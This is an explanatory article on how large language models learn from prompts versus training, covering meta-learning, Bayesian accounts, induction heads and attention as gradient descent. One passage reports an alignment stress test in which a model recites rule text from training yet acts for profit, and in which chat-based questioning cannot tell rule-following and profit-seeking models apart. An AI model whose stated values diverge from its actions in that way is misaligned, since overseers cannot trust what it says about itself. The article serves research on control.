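# In-context and in-weights learning in large language models: how they relate and why it matters for control

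## Two ways a language model can learn

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. New information can change its behaviour in two ways. People can put the information in the prompt, the text the model receives, which researchers call in-context learning, or they can train the model on it, which researchers call in-weights learning. Training also affects how the model responds to information it later receives in either way. The difference between the two affects how far developers can control a model, because deleting a fact from a trained network is harder than deleting a sentence from a prompt.

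### Weights, activations and the stages of training

Software splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text given to the model before the answer starts, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation and any attached documents.

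The weights are the billions of stored numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. They are the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input.

Training changes the weights through gradient updates. A loss L measures how badly the model predicted; for next-token prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight in the full set θ, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. One update moves every weight a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss:

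θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across varied text, often trillions of tokens, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Midtraining follows on a smaller, more specialised mixture of data, and fine-tuning uses less data still. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts and responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, and the updates favour those that score well. During deployment, people use the model, normally with its weights frozen.

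"Midtraining" is the most loosely defined of these terms. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) reports no standard definition and applies the word to any intermediate phase, including phases with instruction-formatted data. Alignment researchers tend to use it more narrowly, for training on ordinary documents before any fine-tuning on conversations, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) do in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*.

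### One fact, two places

A language model can learn the fact "xyz is Cleopatra", where "xyz" is an invented name, in two ways. A user can write that sentence in a prompt and then ask what xyz did for a living. Alternatively, a developer can fine-tune the model on the sentence, and a user can later ask the same question without including the sentence in the prompt. In both cases the right answer is that xyz was a queen. The example comes from a fine-tuning experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024).

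When the sentence is in the prompt, the model has to match two mentions of the same person within one text. Linguists call this coreference, and models get a lot of practice at it from pronouns. When the sentence is in the training data, the gradient updates raise the probability of "Cleopatra" after "xyz is", but this alone doesn't guarantee a good answer to a question about xyz's occupation. The model must connect a training document with a prompt that never mentions Cleopatra, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. In both cases, part of the answer comes from pretraining, because neither version of the sentence includes the fact that Cleopatra was a queen.

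In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In-weights learning is a change in behaviour caused by training updates to the weights, and it persists across prompts. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested each separately. Their network read eight handwritten characters, each paired with a label, then had to label a ninth character. To test in-context learning, they used characters absent from training and randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, so the network could get the answer only from the context. To test in-weights learning, they kept the labels from training and left the queried character out of the context, so the network had to rely on its weights. Guessing would succeed half the time on the in-context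 test and about once in 1,600 tries on the in-weights test.

The first difference between the two ways of learning the Cleopatra fact is where the fact is stored. In a prompt, it is a string of text, and while the model runs it also affects the activations computed from that text. After fine-tuning, it is a slight shift spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, and there is no entry for "xyz" that an engineer could look up.

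The two ways of learning also differ in how long what is learned lasts. A model can use a fact in its prompt for as long as the text stays there, but a new conversation starts without it. Products that keep memory files get around this by copying saved text into later prompts. A fact in the weights is present in every conversation and every copy of the model until more training disturbs it, which can happen quickly. Each fine-tuning step follows the gradient for the new data, and when that gradient opposes the one for the old data, the step makes the model worse on the old data. Liu and colleagues measure this forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning.

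A model can retain knowledge but stop acting on it. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of rules rather than simply seeking profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the same ship was the right choice under the charter and the most profitable one. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

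A fact in a prompt is easier to inspect than a fact in the weights. A prompt is plain text that the developer and any monitoring program can read, though a user may not see instructions the developer has added. Nobody can read weights this way, so people usually ask the model questions instead. The ship experiment gives a reason to distrust this method. Answers from the charter-following model and the profit-seeking one showed about equal knowledge of the clauses and expressed about the same preference for rules over profit, so someone who tested them only by chatting would have taken them for the same model.

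To remove the fact from a prompt, someone deletes the sentence, along with any earlier answers that repeat it, and runs the model again. To remove it from the weights, a developer can restore a copy saved before the training, which also loses everything learned since, or train further and hope that the new updates undo the old ones. Baines and colleagues give reason to doubt that further training removes what a model learned earlier. In a variant with reinforcement learning, a model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted, word for word, charter phrases that had appeared only in midtraining, and then chose profit anyway.

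### Learning to learn

Meta-learning is learning that changes how a system learns from later data. A slow outer loop, usually spread over many tasks, shapes a learner, which then learns one new task quickly in an inner loop. Researchers have built the inner loop in two classic ways, which correspond closely to the two places where the Cleopatra fact can be.

One way keeps gradient updates in the inner loop and uses the outer loop to find good starting weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known version, MAML. For each sampled task i, MAML takes a trial step from the shared starting weights θ:

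θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

It then changes the starting weights so that the loss *after* the trial step falls, summed over tasks:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Here α and β are step sizes. The outer update differentiates through the inner one, so MAML optimizes the starting weights for performance after adaptation, not before it. The paper says the method trains a model "to be easy to fine-tune".

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduces Reptile, which drops the differentiation. Reptile trains on one task for several steps, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and repeats this with another task. An example with sine waves of random height and phase shows that two networks can behave alike yet learn very differently from the same data. A network trained on all the waves at once learns to output zero everywhere, because zero is their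 average. A network prepared by Reptile also outputs roughly zero at first, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points from a new wave, it traces the whole curve.

Nichol and colleagues also explained why this simple procedure helps. With a single inner step, Reptile is ordinary training on the average loss. With several steps, an approximation of the update contains an extra term that increases the inner product between gradients from different batches of the same task. When that inner product is positive, a step that improves the model on one batch also improves it on the other. This property is called gradient alignment, and the argument for it does not depend on the algorithm being designed for meta-learning.

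The other classic form, memory-based meta-learning, keeps the weights fixed during the inner loop and learns through changes in the activations. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which carries activations forward from each step to the next. They trained it by reinforcement learning on many randomly generated problems, feeding it its own past actions and rewards. They kept the activations between attempts at the same problem and cleared them when a new problem began. The slowly trained weights came to encode a learning algorithm, and the activations held the information gathered about the current problem. One family of problems was the bandit, a row of slot-machine arms with unknown odds. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network earned an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a strong hand-designed method, and 49.9 for random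 choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9, below the Gittins index at 463.7.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran a similar experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. After 20,000 training episodes, they set the network's learning rate to zero, so its weights could no longer change, and gave it 300 new two-armed bandits. It still improved within each one and did better than two standard bandit algorithms. When they left the reward signal out of its input, it did no better than chance. They stress that the learning procedure a network acquires can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained its weights, so knowing how developers trained a network is not enough to tell how it will learn from its input.

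Nichol and colleagues argue that a MAML-style learner falls back on gradient descent, a sensible general method, when it meets data unlike anything in its training. A learner that adapts only through its activations has no such fallback, because its procedure is fitted to the family of tasks it was trained on. However, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that under restrictive conditions (squared loss, fixed features and a linear output), adapting parameters explicitly and adapting implicitly to context amount to the same form of regression. Even when the two methods make the same predictions, only the parameter changes remain once the input is gone.

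### How the GPT-3 paper applied the idea to prompts

In the experiments with bandits and sine waves, researchers had to construct a set of tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3, described the same structure in a model trained on ordinary text. Pretraining was the outer loop. Text is full of small repeated tasks, such as lists of sums or of corrected spellings, and a model that picks up the pattern early in a passage predicts the rest of it better. The inner loop, which the paper called "in-context learning", was whatever happened inside the network as it read one sequence.

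"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (Brown et al., 2020) compared prompts with no worked examples (zero-shot), one (one-shot) and as many as would fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. None of these tests involved gradient updates. Fine-tuning for a single task typically took thousands of labelled examples or more.

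Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 really learned anything from those prompts. They meant their terms to cover both a model that acquires a task from scratch and one that recognises a task from pretraining. They thought that using a made-up word defined in the prompt looks like new learning, whereas the ability to translate must come from training. Sewon Min, a researcher interviewed for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, takes a stricter view. Min argues that if learning means gaining an ability the model lacked before, it requires gradient updates, and a prompt only helps to locate abilities that are already there. The Cleopatra prompt fits both descriptions, because the model applies a skill it already had to a link between xyz and Cleopatra that is new to it.

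Defining in-context learning by its effect on behaviour avoids having to settle this. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) counts any case in which earlier context substantially improves later predictions. This includes following an instruction, playing a role and working out what "it" refers to, as well as few-shot prompting. The broad definition suits questions of control better because developers and users mostly put instructions and documents into prompts, with few worked examples.

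### Three separate questions

Discussions of how models learn often conflate three questions. The Cleopatra sentence helps distinguish them because each question corresponds to a different comparison.

- What does the model learn from a prompt? Hold the weights fixed and compare its answers about xyz with and without the sentence in the prompt.
- What does it learn from training? Leave the sentence out of the prompt and compare the answers before and after fine-tuning on it.
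- How does earlier training alter either kind of learning? Take two models with different training histories, make both comparisons on each, and see whether the sentence has a different effect.

Meta-learning concerns a model's training history, whichever kind of inner loop is involved. A model that ignores "xyz is Cleopatra" in its prompt may never have been good at using such statements, or fine-tuning may have taught it to rely on its weights instead. Testing that one model cannot show which explanation is right. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that the fine-tuning explanation is possible. They brought out either in-context or in-weights behaviour in a large language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

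Earlier training can likewise change what a model learns from later training. In the ship experiment, Baines and colleagues gave the same kind of ambiguous fine-tuning to a second model, which had been trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers during midtraining. This model then chose profit 92% of the time, while the model trained on the charter had followed the charter 90% of the time.

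## How next-word training produces a model that learns from its prompt

Next-token training rewards a model for inferring things about the text it is reading. It rewards spotting a repeated task early in a passage, as Brown and colleagues argued for GPT-3. It also rewards working out the passage's source, such as a chemistry textbook or a football forum, which the text often doesn't name.

### Why the best predictor infers the task

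Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this argument precise for memory-based meta-learning. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the training as a loop. Each round clears the network's memory, draws a hidden task τ with probability p(τ), generates a sequence x from that task, and updates the weights to reduce the log loss on x. The network never sees τ. Over many rounds, the sequence x turns up with probability

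p(x) = Σ_τ p(τ) p(x | τ)

Let q(x) be the probability that a predictor gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. Its expected log loss splits into two parts:

E[−log q(x)] = −Σₓ p(x) log p(x) + Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first part is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The best possible predictor therefore gives every sequence exactly the probability p(x). To get its next-token prediction, divide the probability of the context plus the next token by the probability of the context alone:

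p(next | context) = Σ_τ p(next | τ, context) p(τ | context)

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive. By Bayes' rule, p(τ | context) is proportional to p(τ), the task's frequency in training, multiplied by p(context | τ), the probability that this task would produce this context. The posterior predictive is an average over tasks, and as Ortega and colleagues point out, it changes as the context grows. Each new token shifts the average towards the tasks that predicted that token well.

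The formula also limits the extra loss from not knowing the task. Because p(x) is at least p(τ) p(x | τ), the predictor's total loss is at most −log p(τ) more than that of a predictor that knows τ from the start, however long the sequence. This limit is one bit, the loss from guessing a single fair coin toss, for a task that supplied half the training sequences, and about 20 bits for a task that supplied one in a million. Bringing out a behaviour that was rare in training may thus take more evidence, but a long enough prompt can supply it.

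### Ten coin tosses and two answers

Suppose each task is a coin with a hidden bias θ, its probability of landing heads. One predictor trains on coins of every bias, all equally common. Another trains only on coins of bias 0.1 and 0.9, in equal numbers. Both then read the same ten tosses, seven of them heads.

The first predictor averages over all biases, which gives

p(heads) = ∫ θ · θ⁷(1−θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1−θ)³ dθ = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

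This is Laplace's rule, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). The second predictor weighs only two possibilities. The 0.9 coin produces these tosses with probability 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ and the 0.1 coin with probability 0.1⁷ × 0.9³, a ratio of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The predictor therefore treats the coin as the 0.9 one and gives heads a probability of about 0.90.

| Tosses in the context | Trained on every bias | Trained on 0.1 and 0.9 |
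|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The two predictors give the same answer when the context contains no tosses, and each is optimal for the coins it trained on. But if the coin has a bias of 0.7, the second predictor never converges to that value, because its training gave it zero probability. Its loss settles at about 1.10 bits per toss, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always answering 50%.

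Small networks come close to the formula in practice. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with known optimal solutions. The trained networks behaved almost identically to those solutions, and runs from different starting weights converged on the same behaviour. The researchers also mapped the networks' internal states onto the running counts that an optimal program would keep. The mapping is weaker evidence than the behaviour, because untrained networks often scored about as well on the measure of matching states.

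Genewein and colleagues trained networks on tosses of coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them to a narrower set of coins, either by adding a short prefix to the input or by training the weights further. For a single coin of bias 0.2, a prefix of six specially tuned vectors made the networks optimal, but the best prefix of six ordinary heads and tails did not. For an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, no prefix reached the optimum, even at 25 items, but further training did. After any run of tosses, the ideal predictor for coins of every bias has a probability distribution over biases with one peak, while the mixture requires two. Tosses in a prompt can only update the prior learned in training, whereas further training can replace it.

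### From coins to documents

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applied the same reasoning to text. In its model, each document has a latent concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, that determines what tends to follow what. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Biographies often give a name and then a nationality, so the examples point to a pattern that was already in GPT-3's training data.

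Such a prompt is strange text, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed when the documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states. With more examples, the error falls to the lowest achievable level, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples add in error. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large language models, again treating the prompt as evidence about latent concepts.

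### Where models depart from the ideal

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains that a network matches the formula only if some setting of its weights can represent the optimal predictor and training finds that setting. A network with too little capacity may have no such setting. When Mikulik and colleagues reduced their networks' memory, the networks could no longer retain enough information to perform optimally.

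Finite training also limits the prior in the derivation to the tasks that the network trained on. If the list of training tasks is fixed, the network minimises training loss by treating every new context as one of them, as *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues call this the memorising predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), and contrast it with a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution that the training tasks came from. Their networks sometimes learned the generalising predictor even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. They explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity, affected by both task variety and training length. A network that doesn't reach the lowest training loss can therefore handle new tasks better than one that does.

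Another departure is that shuffling the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answers, whereas Laplace's rule gives 8/12 whether the seven heads come first or last. The small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial documents were also sensitive to order. This doesn't refute the Bayesian account of text, because the order of sentences in real documents carries information, unlike the order of independent coin tosses.

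*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven full-sized language models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on the coin problem. It showed them 100 tosses and compared their forecasts with Laplace's rule. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often moved too little, and those of larger models often overshot towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give visibly different forecasts for the same tosses depending on whether the tosses arrived one per turn or in a single prompt.

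An earlier coin study, *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), attributed such deviations mainly to miscalibrated priors and found that the models' updating was broadly Bayesian. Miscalibrated priors could explain some of the overshooting, since the predictor trained on 0.1 and 0.9 coins also looks overconfident compared with Laplace's rule. But a prior about coins seems less likely to explain the effect of the delivery format.

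### Recognising a task and learning one

The coin of bias 0.7 raises the question of whether a language model can use its prompt to learn a task that was absent from its training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from how the examples look and applying what the model learned about it in pretraining. Task learning means learning a new mapping from inputs to labels. A model could use either ability when given film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", so researchers altered the labels to tell the two apart.

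Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with random ones. Across six language models, each tested with two prediction methods, performance dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points. When the models predicted labels directly, using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the right set. The examples therefore seem to have helped mostly by showing the model which task to do.

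Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels instead, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50%. Small models' scores barely changed. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed examples.

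The two results are compatible. Random labels don't consistently support any other task, so the familiar one remains the best explanation of the prompt. Flipped labels do consistently support the reverse task, but a model still needs enough evidence to overcome a strong prior in favour of the familiar one. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones.

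Wei and colleagues also found that later training shifts this balance. They compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models were better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", with the smallest gaining 9.6 points. But when the labels were flipped, the fine-tuned models were more likely to keep to the usual meanings. Measured against those meanings, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance.

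Pan and colleagues compared random labels with abstract ones, such as numbers reassigned for each prompt. Accuracy with random labels, their measure of recognition, stayed roughly flat as models grew and prompts gained examples, while accuracy with abstract labels rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones. Pan and colleagues concede that this may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the new symbols to concepts it already has. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) develops a related idea, treating a task with zero probability in pretraining as a combination of subtasks that did occur there.

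### How well current models learn unfamiliar tasks

Newer tests use material that a model is unlikely to have seen. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned invented formal languages either from up to 32 examples in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made models more proficient in the language taught, though a few did nearly as well from the prompt alone. Models taught either way generalised well only to the most similar of the other languages.

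*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 long contexts in which experts wrote new knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the contexts, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst, solving about 11%, when they had to work out a pattern from data or operate inside a simulated environment, with no stated rule to apply.

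These scores understate what the models learned, because a solution had to meet all of the roughly 17 criteria for its task, and roughly a third or more of failures included formatting errors. But in more than half of the failures, the models ignored relevant material in the context.

Models have since improved greatly on another test of unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, gives a model puzzle games whose rules and goals it must discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, in a set-up that let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in December, using a special adapter for the provider's system. The games are new to the models, but the skill of exploring and testing guesses may still come from training.

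A model also needs continued access to what it learns during such a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its scores when the company retained its reasoning between moves and turned on compaction, which condenses older material to fit in the context. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved more than the first.

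## What the network computes when it learns from examples in the prompt

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a good model makes from its prompt, but many different calculations could produce them. Researchers have tried to find which calculation networks perform by switching off parts of trained language models and by training small networks on problems with known solutions.

### Attention and induction heads

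Almost all large language models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates that vector by adding another vector to it. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately.

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the current token, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token so far, and adds up the values in proportion to the match. Apart from a constant scale factor, the formula is

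output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The rule for aᵢ, called softmax, turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. Only attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so in-context learning has to originate in attention heads, as *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out.

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the prompt. Suppose a story mentions an invented character, Zorv Pell, and later reaches the word "Zorv" again. The model has never met this name, but two heads in different layers can work out what comes next:

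1. At the word "Pell", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds the information "preceded by Zorv" to Pell's vector.
2. At the second "Zorv", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches the key "preceded by Zorv", so its attention goes to "Pell".
3. The later head copies "Pell" from that position, which raises the probability of "Pell" as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. It needs the early head, because otherwise the key for "Pell" would contain nothing about the word before it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) identifies induction heads by giving a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict them. For each token in the second copy, the paper measures how much attention each head gives to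 the token that followed it in the first copy.

When a token has appeared many times, the same circuit can average over what followed it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols in which each symbol sets the odds for the next. In some of the networks, an induction head estimated these odds by counting what followed every earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Other networks, trained on fewer sets of odds, became memorising predictors like those Wurgaft and colleagues describe, and used a different circuit. This circuit condensed the whole sequence into a vector that indicated which set of odds from training was in use, and later layers used the vector to retrieve the memorised odds.

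### Function vectors

Most few-shot tasks require more than copying. If a prompt gives several words with their opposites and then a new word, the right answer isn't in the prompt. In language models, the outputs of some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. It plays a role similar to that of the vector in Gibson and colleagues' memorising circuit.

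To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt record each head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and insert the average output of one head at a time. A head scores highly if this makes the right answer more likely. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads. In most of the models they tested, inserting this vector into the shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy.

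Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with averages across tasks, which removes the heads' information about the particular prompt, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models.

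The strongest function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, which could explain why induction heads at first seemed to matter somewhat. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads alone, disabling induction heads in models above 1 billion weights did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads remained harmful even with the top induction heads left intact. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

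Earlier work had credited induction heads with most in-context learning, largely because it used a different measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though less clearly as models grew. The measure can also mislead, as when disabling most other heads in the 2022 paper's experiments appeared to increase in-context learning, because it made ordinary prediction worse and left more for the context to improve.

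Function-vector heads therefore matter more than induction heads for prompts made of worked examples, although many of them were induction heads earlier in training. The evidence covers models of up to 7 billion weights and tasks with short answers. Retrieving a name or a clause from a long document may depend more on copying.

### A gradient step inside an attention head

Locating a function vector doesn't explain how a network turns the examples into a summary of the task. Researchers can fully explain this for one kind of problem, fitting a line to data, where attention performs the arithmetic of a gradient update.

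Take a prompt with two examples of an unknown rule y = wx. Input 1 gives 2, input 2 gives 4, and the model has to predict the output for input 3. Ordinary training would start from w = 0 and reduce the loss

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

At w = 0 the gradient is −Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ = −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. One step of size 0.2 gives w = 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the prediction for input 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

Now take an attention head without the softmax, so that each value counts in direct proportion to the match between query and key. Researchers call this linear attention. Let the keys be the example inputs, the values the example outputs and the query the new input, and scale the result by 0.2. The head computes

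0.2 × [2 × (1×3) + 4 × (2×3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The answers agree because the two procedures compute the same sum with the brackets in different places:

(η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ) x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

Training (left) computes w and then applies it to the query x, whereas attention (right) compares x with each example without computing w.

The step size is part of the head's weights, so it can't be right for every prompt. It is exactly right here because the squared inputs add up to 5, and 1/5 is 0.2. With the examples (2, 4) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, one step gives w = 5.2, and the prediction for input 3 is 15.6 instead of 6.

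von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved the general version. For inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions, some setting of a linear attention head's weights reproduces a gradient step on the squared error, and stacking such layers gives one step per layer. This shows what a transformer can compute, not what training produces, a gap that *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also stresses.

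### What small trained networks do

To find out what trained networks compute, researchers use a test described in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each prompt contains input–output pairs from a linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the network has to predict. Every prompt uses a newly drawn rule, so memorising one doesn't help.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on such prompts, each with ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. After a simple rescaling, they could average the trained weights with the ones from their proof without changing the loss. The trained layer and the gradient step also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The step size was too big for these inputs and the error grew rapidly, as with the examples (2, 4) and (3, 6).

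Deeper networks, with two or five layers, outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to speed up the fitting. Von Oswald and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that runs an optimization of its own, whether or not it has aims.

Von Oswald and colleagues' proof assumes that each token contains both an input and its output, but ordinary prompts put these in separate tokens. When they trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, the first layer learned to combine neighbouring tokens and the second performed one gradient step. The first layer's role resembles that of the early head in an induction circuit. They expect their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

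Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that standard transformers with softmax can carry out a gradient step. They proved the same for an update of ridge regression, which solves directly for the best-fitting weights with a penalty on large ones. When they trained such transformers, the algorithm that best matched the networks' behavior depended on depth. A single gradient step was the closest match for one-layer networks, though not a very close one. Networks with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares, the exact best fit.

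Akyürek and colleagues also added random noise to the example outputs. Large networks then behaved most like ridge regression with the penalty that is optimal under Bayes' rule for that amount of noise. In this case the Bayesian and algorithmic accounts describe the same behaviour, because ridge regression is a way to calculate the best answer under Bayes' rule.

Akyürek and colleagues then looked for signs of the calculation in the activations using probes, which are small separate networks trained to read a chosen quantity. The sum Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ became readable around layer 7, and the fitted weights around layer 12. Probes did much worse on a network trained with one fixed rule, which could do its task without learning from the prompt. They call this evidence preliminary. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

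Most of this theory assumes linear attention and numerical outputs, but language models use softmax and choose among discrete tokens. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied a setting closer to language models by training one-layer networks to classify points. With softmax, the networks' predictions matched one step of kernel gradient descent, in which examples closer to the query have more weight. The step was also smaller when many examples lay close to the query.

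### A context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer block given a context produces exactly the same output as it would without the context if its feed-forward weights had received a particular small change. The result applies to any prompt and doesn't require linear attention.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let a be the attention block's output at the query token when there is no context, and a_C its output when there is one. The feed-forward block begins by multiplying this output by a weight matrix W. A change ΔW reproduces the effect of the context if

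(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = W(a_C − a). As long as a isn't zero, one solution is

ΔW = W(a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying both sides by a confirms the formula, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels, leaving W(a_C − a). This ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one another. Other matrices would also work, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

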